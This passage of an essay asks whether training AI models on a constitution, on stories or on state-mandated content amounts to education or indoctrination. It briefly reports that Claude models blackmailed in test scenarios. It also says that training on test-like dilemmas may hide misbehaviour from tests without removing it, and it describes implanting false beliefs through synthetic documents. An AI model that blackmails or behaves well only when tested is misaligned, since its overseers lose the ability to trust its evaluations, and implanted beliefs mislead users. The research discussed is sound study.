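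The quality of the reasons mattered. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution as closely as possible. Without this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

Teachers have long argued that pupils who understand the reasons for a rule can apply it to new cases, and these results suggest that something similar is true of models. They don't show that a model behaves well because it accepts the reasons. Rewriting an answer can improve many things besides its reasoning. Also, "reasons" here means the explanation the user sees, which may differ from the process that produced the choice. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might memorize the constitution without internalizing it.

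Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on dilemmas like those in the test can also make misbehaviour harder to detect, because it removes the behaviour from the test without substantially reducing it elsewhere. A model trained this way resembles the one that used a false law of gravity in its calculations but rejected the law when asked to find errors. A value that a model acts on in one setting but not in another would be a weak result for either education or indoctrination.

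Some of the original misbehaviour seems to have come from pretraining. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think it then treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs tend to do in science fiction. Training on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the problem considerably, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail. Training on stories is gentler than drill but less open to argument, because a story has no thesis to dispute.

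The outcome test has hardly been applied to values. Slocum and colleagues implanted only factual beliefs, and the reported experiments on Claude measured whether it behaved well, not whether it would reconsider a value after hearing a good argument against it. A developer may not want it to reconsider, because people try to talk models into helping with dangerous projects, and a model that yields to every clever argument would be unsafe. Parents likewise hope that a teenager won't let a persuasive friend talk them into a crime. That hope is compatible with education if the teenager can still discuss the rule calmly with someone who has no interest in breaking it. Researchers could test whether models can also discuss a rule openly while resisting pressure to break it.

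### Content that a state requires

Governments can also decide what models should say. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Official political doctrine is the standard example of indoctrination under the content test. A government also comes close to meeting the intention test if it wants citizens to hear the approved answer however strong the evidence against it. But a legal requirement alone doesn't make teaching indoctrination, since many countries require schools to teach evolution and few people would call it that. Whether required teaching is indoctrination depends on whether teachers may present the evidence and answer objections.

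The effect of a ban on certain information depends on how a developer complies with it. The simplest ways are to train the model to refuse certain questions or to block its answers with separate software. The model may still have the information from pretraining. That is censorship, and the model is more like a teacher who has to avoid a subject than a pupil who has been indoctrinated.

A more thorough developer could train the model on thousands of documents that all support the official version. Slocum and colleagues' indirect questions could help tell these cases apart. If a model declines to discuss an event but takes it into account when estimating something that depends on it, the training has mainly changed what the model says. If its estimates also follow the official version, the training has changed what the model treats as true.

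Their results give some reason for concern about the second approach. The false beliefs that were hardest to detect were about plausible recent events, such as whether a country withdrew an application to join an international group. Governments often want to change this kind of record. The method also worked at least as well on larger models, and it still worked when the models had information about it, so greater ability may not protect a model against it.

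The main victims of such training might be the model's users. Whether or not closing a model's mind can wrong it, people who rely on the model for history or news could end up with beliefs they have little chance to check. Taylor's approach suits this case well because the government, the developer and the model would each contribute to the result.

### Habits before reasons

Defenders of training can point out that children don't begin with reasons either. In 1963, the philosopher R. S. Peters called this a paradox of moral education. Adults want children to act on good reasons, but children need habits of honesty and fairness long before they can understand the reasons for them. Peters compared habit to a courtyard that children must cross to reach the palace of reason. On this view, early training without reasons is acceptable if it prepares the learner to examine the habits later.

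The claim that a model has no earlier view for training to override is also a weak defence against the charge of indoctrination. A network with random weights has no earlier view, but a newborn has almost none either, and people can indoctrinate children from birth. The defence is weaker still for later training, because by then the model has absorbed expectations from a vast amount of text, and Kutasov and colleagues explicitly set out to change them.

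The more serious difference from childhood is that children gain more control over what they learn from as they grow up. They choose some of their own experience from the time they can crawl and point, and later they can read books their parents dislike, meet people who disagree with their teachers, and eventually leave home. A model doesn't choose its training data and can't move to another developer. Models that search the web have some opportunity to inquire because they choose sources within a task, but their training also influences where they look and what they trust.

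Models also have some opportunity to object. They can criticize a rule in conversation, and the constitution lists several Claude models among its contributors, which is more say than most pupils have in their school's curriculum. But a model that comments on the constitution after training on an earlier version is a little like a graduate reviewing the school that shaped their standards. Its approval is weak evidence that the constitution's standards are right, though an objection would deserve more attention.

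A perfectly open-minded model would still have trouble retaining a correction. If a user persuades it, with excellent evidence, that one of its beliefs is wrong, the next conversation starts with the old belief unless software saves the correction. Copies of the model also keep the old belief in their other conversations. While a person can keep a new view without their old teachers' permission, a model usually needs its developer to train the correction in.
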